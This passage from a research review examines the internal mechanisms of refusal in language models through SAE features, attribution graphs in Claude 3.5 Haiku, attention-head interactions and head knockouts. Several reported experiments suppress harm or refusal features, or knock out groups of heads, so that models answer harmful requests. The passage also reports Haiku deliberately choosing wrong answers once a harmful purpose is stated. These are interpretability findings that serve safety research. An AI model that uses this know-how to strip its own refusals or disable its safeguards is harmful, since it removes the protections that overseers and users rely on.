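These figures cannot show whether the two directions combine additively. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used here, divides a total among its inputs so that the shares always sum to that total, even when the inputs interact. If the fictional framing weakened the effect of the harmful topic, for example, the method would still assign each a separate number.

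Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, gives a clearer example of features that suppress a tendency to decline. Among the SAE studies, research on how harm features drive refusal features comes closest to testing a benign cue alongside a harmful one.

### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they identified a small set of SAE features that influence refusal. They treated the features that appeared in all seven sets (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some sets as harm features. Because this distinction depends on how many sets a feature appears in, a feature for harm in general would count as a refusal feature.

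The researchers tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features by setting the harm features' activations to negative values. They measured the refusal features at the template tokens after the instruction, where those features are most active. As a control, they did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| | Gemma: harm features | Gemma: random | Llama: harm features | Llama: random |
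|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal-feature activity | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Drop in probability of "I" as first word | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Many refusals begin with the word "I", so the second row roughly measures the effect on behaviour. Both rows suggest that harm features influence refusal features, which then influence the reply. The size of the effect is less certain. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so negative values do more than remove a feature. Yeo and colleagues also selected the harm features for their influence on refusal, so these features would be expected to have a larger effect than a random set.

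About half of the refusal features' activity remained, so other inputs must also support it. Some of these inputs may be harm features that the search missed, because the researchers deliberately kept the sets small.

They next compared harmful requests that had been reworded to seem innocent with plain versions that the model refused. When a model answered the reworded request, its refusal features were much less active than on the plain version, by 73 percent in Gemma and 40 percent in Llama. When it refused the reworded request as well, they were only 18 percent less active in Gemma and 10 percent less active in Llama. On the reworded requests that the models answered, harm features were 49 percent less active in Gemma but only 10 percent less active in Llama.

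In Llama, then, the harm features kept most of their activity under the new wording, while the refusal features lost a large part of theirs. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can register harm without refusing. It also counts against the idea that an innocent context works only by stopping harm features from forming. The new wording could have lowered the refusal features by a fixed amount or weakened their response to the harm features.

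A further experiment came close to separating these possibilities. Yeo and colleagues used harmful requests followed by a phrase presenting them as fiction or satire. After each word of the phrase, they measured how far the activity of the refusal features had fallen, and how much further it fell if they also suppressed the harm features. In an example from Gemma, a single word marking the request as fictional caused a large fall, and suppressing the harm features had much less additional effect after that word than before it. Additive competition predicts the same additional effect before and after the word.

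The shortfall may only reflect the measure, however, because a refusal feature's activity cannot fall below zero. In Gemma, suppressing the harm features reduced refusal-feature activity by 50 percent on average, and a full phrase reduced it by 72 percent. These effects could not add, because they total 122 percent. In Llama, the reductions were 49 and 35 percent, which total 84 percent, so the same comparison would be more informative there. The refusal signal would be a better measure still, because it can fall below zero.

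Joad and colleagues found a similar division across their 11 categories of refusal. A core of SAE features was active for many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of specialised ones accounted for differences in style. Steering with a small set of these features had much the same effect whichever category the set came from. This supports their explanation that so many directions work like a single control because each contains part of the shared core. They measured the features at the token just before the reply, so the core probably has more to do with producing a refusal than with recognising a reason for one.

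### Components with separate effects

Two kinds of refusal can also depend on different features in the same layer. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) says. Gemma-2-9B-IT normally refuses or deflects both. The researchers computed one direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions and another that separates self-reference questions from ordinary ones. The cosine similarity between these directions was 0.25. Their cosine similarities with the usual refusal direction were 0.68 for harm and 0.24 for self-reference, so the usual direction appears to contain some of both.

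For each kind of refusal, they then removed the 250 SAE features in layer 20 most associated with it. The table gives the refusal rate in percent, counting softer deflections as refusals.

| Features removed | Harmful requests | Self-reference questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Harm features | 55 | 100 | 0 |
| Self-reference features | 95 | 35 | 0 |

Each set affected its own kind of refusal and had almost no effect on the other. The bottom row exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the refusal rate comes from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. When a language model judged the same replies, it found that formal refusals of self-reference questions had fallen only from 65 to 40 percent. Deflections replaced most of the lost refusals, and only 10 percent of replies were neither refusals nor deflections.

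Adding the features had smaller effects. When the researchers set either group to its usual strength on 50 ordinary questions, Gemma refused 8 with the harm features and 7 with the self-reference features. It refused none in 150 trials with random features. The reasons it gave again matched the features. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is "potentially dangerous".

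In their main experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added a harm direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and ordinary requests, to Gemma's activations on ten self-reference questions. Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave between 1.1 and 2.2. The list of phrases included "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects a shift to more formulaic refusals. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised phrases such as "as an AI" only from 0.2 to 2.8. The harm direction therefore seems to influence the vocabulary of a refusal as well as its likelihood.

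It is less clear whether these are two separate mechanisms. The researchers favour that interpretation because the two sets of features took effect at different depths. In layer 9, removing self-reference features had some effect, while removing harm features had almost none. Removing harm features had a clear effect in layer 20. But in layer 31, removing harm features also made the model somewhat more compliant on self-reference questions. Two early detectors that feed a partly shared final stage would also produce this pattern. The researchers used only 10 prompts to define each direction and 10 to 20 to test most of the removals.

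Separate effects of this kind also do not show that the effects are additive. A question about the system prompt contains little harmful content, so removing harm features should barely change the model's response under any theory. Testing additivity would require some requests with both reasons for refusal and others with only one.

A feature's share of the refusal direction is also an unreliable guide to its role, because many features can appear to make up the direction when the behaviour depends on very few. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposed the refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B, where refusing meant declining to answer a factual question. Several features related to the style of refusals aligned with the direction or were more active when the model declined. Only one of them, which promotes the word that opens a refusal, accounted for the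 causal effect.

### Features that matter only after others are gone

Redundancy among features is the SAE evidence that most clearly conflicts with simple addition. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of SAE features whose removal would change a refusal into a harmful answer. Across 861 harmful prompts, they collected 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing the features found for a given prompt produced a harmful answer on about 33 percent of prompts in Gemma and 70 percent in Llama. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features changed the outcome on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

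The researchers then checked whether these features were active on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Many were not, including 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of prompts on which refusal failed dropped from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. This was unexpected, because removing a feature whose activation is zero should make no difference.

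According to Prakash and colleagues, removing the active features causes some of the inactive ones to switch on and support refusal in their place. They call this a *hydra effect*, a term from earlier research on language models that compensate for damaged components. The pattern is an interaction, similar to the behaviour of an OR gate, because removing the inactive features has no effect while the active ones are intact and a large effect once they are gone. If the effect in the intact model is exactly zero, changing the measurement scale cannot remove the interaction.

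Most of these features are probably not backup detectors of harm, though. In Llama, 74 percent of them became active on the prompt's special tokens after the removal, about 97 percent of those on the marker that opens every text. That marker comes before the whole request, so the activation there is the same for every request and cannot contain information about harm. Features that switch on there must be reacting to the intervention itself. In Gemma, the features switched on at a wider range of tokens, and the opening marker was the most common at 16 percent.

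Such features can still influence refusal, because later tokens attend to the opening marker. When the researchers strengthened these features at that marker in Gemma, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and when they strengthened them further, it refused to discuss meditation. This resembles a change in the bias $b$, which affects every request, more than a second judgement about a particular request. Yeo and colleagues had excluded the opening marker from their analysis of the same two models because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

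The description of the follow-up is confusing on an important point. The researchers say they discarded prompts on which removing the inactive features alone had no effect, but those are the prompts on which one would expect redundancy. They may have meant the reverse. If they meant what they wrote, some of the supposedly inactive features had an effect in the intact model.

The features are also hard to interpret. Some had labels related to harm and violence, but most labels related to programming or punctuation. When the researchers assigned Llama's features to types of harm based on the prompts that activated them, human annotators' labels matched those assignments only 13 percent of the time. One therefore cannot sort the features into reasons for and against refusal to see which kinds back each other up.

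### Factorization machines

Prakash and colleagues also used a statistical model with explicit interaction terms to look for further features. For a request with features of strength $f_i$, a factorization machine predicts

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} \big(v_i^{\top} v_j\big)\, f_i f_j$$

The first two terms are those of the additive score, and the last allows every pair of features to interact. The model gives each feature a short vector $v_i$ and weights each interaction by the dot product of the two features' vectors, so it doesn't have to learn a separate number for each pair. For 1,000 features, vectors of length 20, as used in the study, require 20,000 numbers instead of 499,500. If all the dot products are zero, only additive competition remains.

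The researchers trained the machine on 521 harmful and 521 harmless prompts, and it classified new prompts with 98 percent accuracy. Because the labels recorded whether a prompt was harmful, the machine's interaction terms describe which combinations of features distinguish the two sets. They do not directly measure how features combine to produce refusals.

The researchers looked for new features whose vectors resembled those of features they had already linked to refusal, then tested how the two groups affected each other. In Llama, removing the new features switched off 12 percent of the active earlier ones and reduced the activity of the rest by 81 percent. In Gemma, removing the new features switched off only 3 percent of the active earlier ones and had no effect on the rest, but removing the earlier features switched off all the new ones. These results show that some features depend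 on others. This dependence is compatible with features combining by addition, because removing a feature lowers everything it feeds into even if each step is a plain sum.

The paper includes a comparison with a purely linear model, but only for Llama. The researchers trained a linear probe on the same activations, ranked features by the size of their weights and removed up to 2,000 of them. This changed the outcome on 101 of the 861 prompts, compared with about 490 (57 percent) when they used the features from the factorization-machine stage. They conclude that the features behind refusal interact "in a fundamentally non-linear manner".

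The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two lists of features differ in more than the interaction terms. The factorization machine's list started from features already known to affect refusal, while the probe's list relied on weights alone. A probe can also fit its data without giving a large weight to a feature that duplicates another, even if the chat model uses both. A fairer test would give both methods the same starting features and ranking rule, train them on the refusal signal, and check whether the pairwise terms improve predictions for new requests.

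The selection rule is also poorly suited to redundant features. These act like the inputs of an OR gate, so the interaction between them should be negative. But the rule favours pairs with positive interactions, because features with similar vectors have a positive dot product.

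## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku: competition inside attention

Researchers in the SAE studies mostly changed whole groups of features and measured the overall effect on refusal. Attribution graphs show in more detail how individual features lead to a refusal on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features and grouped related features by hand. They tested the graphs by suppressing or strengthening those groups in Haiku itself.

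### From particular dangers to "harmful request" features

One graph traces Haiku's refusal to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either product on its own. Because its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", the researchers traced what had raised the probability of "I". Features for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them. Those danger features activated "harmful request" features, which activated features for refusing. Features that mark the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant also supported the refusal.

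The researchers then set three groups of features, one at a time, to negative multiples of their usual activations and recorded Haiku's most likely reply:

| Suppressed features | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | Complies, but adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant context | Warns the user immediately instead of refusing |

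When the researchers suppressed the harmful-request features, Haiku stopped refusing but still drew on the information that the mixture is dangerous. This fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal. The last row shows competition between two cautious replies, refusing and warning. Haiku gave a warning once the researchers suppressed the assistant and refusal features, which normally inhibit the features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that post-training favoured the standard apology so strongly that it now replaces a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

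Bleach and ammonia interact in this example, since neither leads to a refusal alone. The interaction could come from adding the evidence for the two chemicals and applying a threshold, as in the earlier example of a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. The danger features may become active whenever the sum is large enough. A graph of one prompt records only the contributions on that prompt, so it cannot distinguish a thresholded sum from a product.

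The transcoder also provides *global weights*, which estimate how strongly one feature feeds another across prompts. Lindsey and colleagues traced these weights back from a general harmful-request feature and found features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. These specific features respond mostly to ordinary text like that in pretraining data, while the general feature responds to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations with an assistant. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to general harmful-request features that trigger refusal.

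They also note, as support, that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is fairly weak evidence, because a dictionary can't learn a feature that its training text rarely activates, even if the model has it. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of training stages in OLMo-3 supports the same account more directly, because it found that post-training built most of the refusal direction.

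On the harmful side, additive competition would require many specific features to feed one general feature, and they do. However, a global weight is a single number for all prompts, so it can't show whether a friendly context changes how much a particular harm feature contributes. The published examples of features that feed the general one also include only harms, not benign contexts.

The later stages seem to involve more than one signal. In graphs of 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced Haiku's refusals. These features fell into loose groups by meaning, so the researchers concluded that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. They see this as consistent with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. When Haiku partly complied with one harmful request, the graphs showed circuits for refusing and complying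 running in parallel.

### A tendency to decline that is on by default

The clearest example of features suppressing a tendency to decline involves missing knowledge. The researchers invented a name, Michael Batkin, and asked Haiku which sport he plays. Haiku apologised and said it had no record of him. In the graph, this reply traces back to "can't answer" features, which are on by default because they receive input directly from features that are active in any conversation with an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

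For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the can't-answer features, which fall to about a tenth of their activity on the Batkin question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the probabilities of Haiku's first word under several interventions, with strengths as multiples of reference activations:

| Question about | Intervention | Probability of first word |
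|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (starting a refusal) 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known-answer features at +5 | "Chess" 51%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name features at −20 | "Chess" 88% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't-answer features at +20 | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | Unknown-name features at +20 | "Basketball" 99% |

A default of this kind is compatible with additive competition. In the additive score, the default is a positive bias and the known-answer features have negative weights. But a feature's activation cannot fall below zero. Once the known-answer features have switched off the can't-answer features, a weak additional reason to decline may have no effect, because it must first overcome the inhibition. Subtraction can therefore act like a gate on later components.

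Suppressing the unknown-name features on the Batkin question made Haiku guess a sport, but strengthening them on the Jordan question did not make it decline. This difference could be evidence for such a gate, since the known-answer features may have blocked the effect of the strengthened ones. Lindsey and colleagues instead treat the Jordan result as a failed prediction, because they had predicted from their graph that Haiku would decline. They cite it as a case where the transcoder may have learned a different mechanism from the one in the model. Both interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity, which suggests that the graph contains only part of the mechanism.

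The default can also fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and inhibited the can't-answer features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper.

"Social gesture" may not work in the same way on the hugging request, by switching off a default refusal. Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated the default circuit only for questions of knowledge, and with harmful requests the default seems to be compliance. Haiku advertises bleach, for example, even when nothing in the request shows that it is innocent. Joad and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because removing a safety direction from Gemma left many of its refusals of unsupported or unclear requests intact.

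### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers offer them as proof that certain mechanisms exist but make no claim about how common they are. The graphs represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. The method also works poorly on long prompts and on obscure or disguised language.

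Two of the limits matter particularly for conflicts between features. By default, a graph contains only active features. If a benign context prevents a refusal by keeping refusal features inactive, the graph will omit both those features and the inhibition. The researchers found the known-answer circuit by comparing two matched questions, and finding each similar mechanism would require its own suitable pair.

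The graphs also cannot explain why a head attends where it does. For a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B, a graph can show that Haiku attended to option B and copied the letter, but not why it attended to that option.

### Attention scores as sums of products

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain where heads attend. A head compares a *query* position, which collects information, with each *key* position that it could collect from. Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of word order, its score for query position $q$ and key position $k$ is

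$$S(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W x_k$$

where $W$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. Now write each activation as a constant vector $\beta$ plus a weighted sum of SAE features, ignoring the SAE's error:

$$x_q = \beta + \sum_i f_i(q)\,\phi_i, \qquad x_k = \beta + \sum_j f_j(k)\,\phi_j$$

Multiplying this out gives

$$S(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, f_i(q)\, f_j(k) + \sum_j f_j(k)\,\beta^{\top}W\phi_j + \sum_i f_i(q)\,\phi_i^{\top}W\beta + \beta^{\top}W\beta, \qquad m_{ij} = \phi_i^{\top} W \phi_j$$

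The first sum covers every pair of a query feature and a key feature. Each term is the product of the two features' strengths and a number $m_{ij}$ that depends on the head's weights. A positive $m_{ij}$ increases attention to positions with that key feature, and a negative one decreases it. Some of the remaining terms involve a single feature.

The head then converts its scores into attention weights $a(q,k)$, and the ratio between the weights of any two positions depends only on the difference between their scores:

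$$\frac{a(q,k)}{a(q,k')} = e^{S(q,k)-S(q,k')}$$

The last two terms of the expanded score are the same for every key position, so they cancel. In this simplified form, a query feature can redirect a head's attention only in combination with features at the key positions. A key feature can also affect attention without a query feature, because the second sum multiplies it by the constant part of the query.

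In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from the same product of queries and keys but break it into interpretable parts with a different method. They also find that a head gives a high score where the features in the query and the key align.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the products with a question about whether a banana is yellow. In some of Haiku's heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key together raised attention, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. Other heads showed the opposite effects. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature in the query and added a "red" one, Haiku's answer changed from yes to no. The effect of "yellow" on these heads therefore depends on the object it describes.

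In multiple-choice questions, the researchers found "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. Certain heads tend to attend to these features at all times, a single-feature effect that comes from the second sum in the formula. The heads attend to them more strongly when a query feature indicates that Haiku needs to give a multiple-choice answer. This interaction between features adds a product from the first sum to the attention score.

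The formula explains the scores for each position, but researchers still have to compare positions to explain where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so they search for them by hand.

### A harmful purpose and a wrong answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a conflict between helping and withholding help, and reported early results in *Circuits Updates*. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers and paired each with a sentence in which the user states a harmful purpose. Haiku answered every question correctly without these sentences, but only 62 (48.1 percent) with them. Haiku had to answer with a letter, so it could withhold the correct answer by choosing the wrong letter. The required answer format also affects refusals in open models.

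The harmful sentences usually did not change which answer Haiku represented as correct. The researchers tested this possible explanation for its wrong choices by comparing the total activity of a "correct answer" feature on the two options. The harmful sentences reduced this activity on the right option, but it remained higher there than on the wrong option in about 93 percent of cases.

With a harmful sentence in the prompt, the heads no longer attended reliably to the correct option. The two options received similar attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more. The researchers therefore ruled out another possibility, that the heads selected the correct answer as usual and a later component reversed the choice.

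Goel and colleagues traced this change mainly to one query feature, which they call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Here it lowered the attention scores by interacting with harm-detection features at the key positions. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same head. The query feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" features, which the researchers had expected it to counteract directly.

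A small example with invented numbers shows what such a product does. Suppose the need for an answer and the "correct answer" feature together add 4 to the right option's score, and "refuse and redirect" and harm detection together subtract 5. The wrong option scores 0 throughout. The right option then has these scores, with its share of the attention between the two options in brackets:

| Harm detection on the right option | "Refuse and redirect" off | "Refuse and redirect" on |
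|---|---|---|
| Absent | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) |
| Present | 4 (98%) | −1 (27%) |

Neither harm detection nor "refuse and redirect" has any effect alone. The double difference of the scores is −5, the same size as the product of the two features. The competition is still additive in one sense, because the head adds −5 to +4. But each of these numbers comes from an interaction between a pair of features, whereas in additive competition as defined earlier, each feature makes its own fixed contribution.

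The products have the same form as the pairwise terms in Prakash and colleagues' factorization machine, but here they follow from the attention head's weights.

Researchers could easily miss the interaction if they tested only harmful prompts. If "refuse and redirect" is equally strong on all of them, the score falls in a straight line as harm detection increases, as it would with a fixed negative weight. Researchers would have to vary the two features separately to see the product. If one harmful sentence activates both features, its effect could grow faster than either feature, because doubling the strength of both would quadruple their product.

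### Steering the two sides of the interaction

The figure of 3.4 standard deviations is not conclusive by itself, because it describes how strongly two features interact through the head's weights, not how much they contribute on a given prompt. The researchers also chose "refuse and redirect" because it had strong negative interactions, so comparing it with random pairs exaggerates how unusual the interaction is.

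The steering results are better evidence. When Goel and colleagues steered negatively on the "refuse and redirect" feature, Haiku's accuracy on the questions with harmful sentences rose from 48.1 to 93 percent, and the heads again attended mainly to the right options. They got the same accuracy by changing only the queries of some middle-layer heads. In that experiment, the feature could still influence the rest of the model directly, so its effect on these queries must account for most of the wrong answers.

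The remaining 7 percent equals the share of cases in which the "correct answer" feature was more active on the wrong option. If the two sets of cases are the same, steering corrected every case in which Haiku still represented the right answer.

Changing harm detection had less consistent effects. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not reliably restore the correct answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent, but the researchers had to intervene in more layers and start earlier in the model.

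The formula offers a plausible explanation for this asymmetry. Removing "refuse and redirect" from the query eliminates every product that contains it, whereas removing one harm-detection feature from the key eliminates only one of those products. Other harm features may then keep the score low. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that Haiku's assessment of harm is spread over several features and many layers. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the activations that their features do not capture, so the explanation is incomplete.

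Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option works because the head's attention depends on the difference between the two scores. In the invented example, lowering the wrong option's score from 0 to −5 gives the right option 98 percent of the attention again, although its own score stays at −1. For the original effect to favour wrong answers, harm detection would normally have to be stronger on the right option. This would make sense if the correct answer is the information that could help the user do harm.

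### How far the mechanism extends

*Circuits Updates* presents its findings as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting. The study covers one model and one narrow format, but Goel and colleagues found signs of a similar mechanism in other kinds of requests. A feature for users listing medical symptoms also interacted negatively with "refuse and redirect", and Haiku tends to refer such users to a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Haiku offered a template for a genuine one.

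Haiku's base model, the version before post-training, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful sentences, so post-training seems to have produced the behaviour. It is unclear whether post-training created the mechanism or adapted one that the base model already had.

Later work suggests that one of the answer-selection heads has a broader function. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which the head was most active. In tasks such as labelling sentiment and continuing a dialogue, the head seemed to find content that Haiku had marked as relevant and copy it into the reply. If "refuse and redirect" also acts on the head in such tasks, it could keep relevant but harmful material out of ordinary replies. However, the researchers examined only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced that the head has a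 single function.

The researchers tested a negative interaction more systematically in another of Haiku's heads. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's query vectors for countries had an average cosine of −0.47 with its key vectors for their own cities, although the corresponding vectors in the residual stream had a cosine of +0.17. Two features can therefore point in similar directions in the residual stream and still reduce attention between the tokens that carry them. The cosine between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction is likewise a poor guide to how they interact in an attention head.

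Harm pressure may also have less effect on models that reason before answering. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses similar questions to test whether models can report their own lies. To establish what a model believes, the researchers first sample its answers without the harmful sentence. In one example, the model chose B in 12 of 15 samples without the sentence and A in 4 of 5 samples with it. But Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, often recognised in its chain of thought that it should refuse and then gave the truthful answer anyway.

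## Patching and knockout of model parts: a gate followed by amplifiers

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, two features interact within a single attention head. Researchers can also test whether whole heads and MLP blocks depend on one another by swapping or disabling one component of an open model and measuring the effect on the others. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) does this for refusal. It proposes that an attention head in the middle of the model acts as a *gate* that starts the refusal, and that several later heads act as *amplifiers* that strengthen the signal.

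### Four ways of examining a head

The account is based on three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, each tested on 120 pairs of prompts. For Phi and Gemma, each pair matched a harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure. For Qwen, each pair matched a question on a sensitive subject in Chinese politics with one about another country, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. Frank combined four methods, using each to answer a different question.

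*Direct logit attribution* estimates how much a head's output raises the scores of refusal words relative to the score of the first word of the answer to the control prompt. It covers only the direct path from the head to the model's output, so it misses any head that works by changing what later heads receive.

In a *directional intervention*, he took a direction that separates sensitive prompts from control prompts and reversed the part of a head's output that lies along it. This tests whether the head can affect the model's output through that direction. The change is several times larger than removing that part would be, so it is weak evidence of how much the head normally contributes.

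*Activation interchange* is activation patching in both directions. Let $\ell$ measure how unlikely the model finds the control answer (the average negative log-probability per token), and let $s$ and $c$ stand for the sensitive and control prompts. For a head $h$,

$$N = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)$$

A head's necessity $N$ is the effect of replacing its activations in the sensitive run with those from the control run. Its sufficiency $S$ is the effect of replacing its activations in the control run with those from the sensitive run. A head with both is a candidate trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier.

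Finally, in a *knockout*, he set the candidate gate's output to zero and measured the direct attribution of later heads again. If their attribution falls, those heads depend on the gate.

In Qwen, head 17 of layer 17 had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency among the ten heads tested. In 10,000 simulations that randomly flipped the signs of the effects, none of the ten heads reached the observed value. Yet this head accounts for less than 1 percent of direct attribution and ranks around 300th of the model's 1,152 heads, so a chart of contributions to the output would have missed it. The ten candidates came from the earlier screens, so the other heads could include a stronger trigger.

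The table shows what happened to later heads after the knockout. The last column gives the gate's necessity as a percentage of the difference in $\ell$ between the sensitive and control prompts.

| Model | Gate's layer | Later heads tested | Weaker | Stronger | Unclear | Gate's necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.4% |
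| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8.4% |

Most later heads weakened, but one in each model became stronger. In Phi, that head was the one Frank identifies as the top amplifier, so the gate does not seem to switch on the most important later head.

### Whether the gate is really a gate

The internal effects are small. On 20 pairs of prompts in Qwen, knocking out the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5 percent on average. Knocking out ten random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9 percent on average and 7.7 percent at most. The gate therefore influences the later heads more than the random heads do, but if the later heads depended on it completely, knocking it out would have reduced their contributions by 100 percent.

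The necessity figures are harder to interpret because $\ell$ measures more than refusal. An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square, even if the model answers freely. Part of the difference in $\ell$ between the prompts therefore comes from the change of subject, so a head could score well by carrying information about the topic. This matters less for harmful requests that the model refuses outright, although the control answers there also concern a different activity.

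A later head's dependence on the gate is compatible with plain addition, as with the SAE features that Prakash and colleagues removed. The interchange results are more informative because $N - S$ is a double difference: it measures how much the head's effect changes with the state of the rest of the model. If the head's effect simply adds to the rest, $N$ and $S$ are equal. A candidate amplifier has a large $N$ and a small $S$, so it has an effect mainly when the rest of the model is processing a sensitive prompt, an interaction similar to an AND gate. For a candidate trigger, both values are large, so its own effect could be purely additive. The amplifiers are therefore better evidence for structured computation than the triggers.

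The log-probability scale could produce some of this interaction. The control answer is the model's preferred continuation of the control prompt, so its probability may already be high there. When a probability is close to 1, adding to the answer's logit barely changes the log-probability, so a head that adds the same amount to the logits in both runs would show a smaller $S$ than $N$.

### From internal effects to refusals

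Frank also tested whether the interventions change what Phi writes. Two annotators labelled 198 responses to harmful requests, 33 per condition, without knowing which intervention had produced each one. They agreed on 194.

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
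| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Knocking out the gate alone made no detectable difference, but removing ten heads spread over several layers ended most refusals. Of the 15 prompts that appeared both with and without the ten-head knockout, 11 changed from refusal to another response, and none changed in the other direction. Refusal in Phi therefore depends on a distributed group of heads, and no single head appears indispensable.

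The drop from 30 refusals to 8 could reflect redundancy, with each layer able to compensate for the other, or an additive score followed by a threshold. Refusal counts near the ceiling cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the refusal score starts at 6, a refusal probability of 99.8 percent, and each of the two single-layer groups lowers it by 3.7. Either group alone leaves a score of 2.3, or 91 percent, which matches 30 out of 33. Both together leave −1.4, or 20 percent, close to the 24 percent that the annotators found for the ten-head group. This is only an illustration, because the ten heads need not be equivalent to the two groups together.

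In Gemma, altering all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, according to an automated count, so the dependence between heads inside Gemma does not predict its replies. A check in Phi gave a similar result. Refusals correlated with the change in an internal signal across all conditions (0.43), but within conditions the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error, and the signal did not predict which prompts would get a different reply.

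The Qwen results concern refusal less directly, because the model answered most of the political questions. An automated count found refusals on 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. The model consistently refused only the eight questions about Tiananmen; its answers on other subjects were factual, slanted or evasive. When Frank added the direction that marks sensitive subjects to the control prompts, the outcome also varied by subject. At the strongest setting, the model refused 75 percent of the controls for questions about Xinjiang. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong, but its answers became slanted. These figures are rough, with eight prompts per subject, but they suggest that the same signal can lead to different kinds of caution.

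It is also unclear how widely the account applies. It comes from a single author, Frank, and covers only political censorship and harmful requests. Frank screened nine further models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for candidate triggers but did not run knockouts on them. In three of these models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the best candidate is in the last layer, so there are no later heads for it to trigger. He does not claim that these heads do the same job as the three gates.

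### Context before the gate

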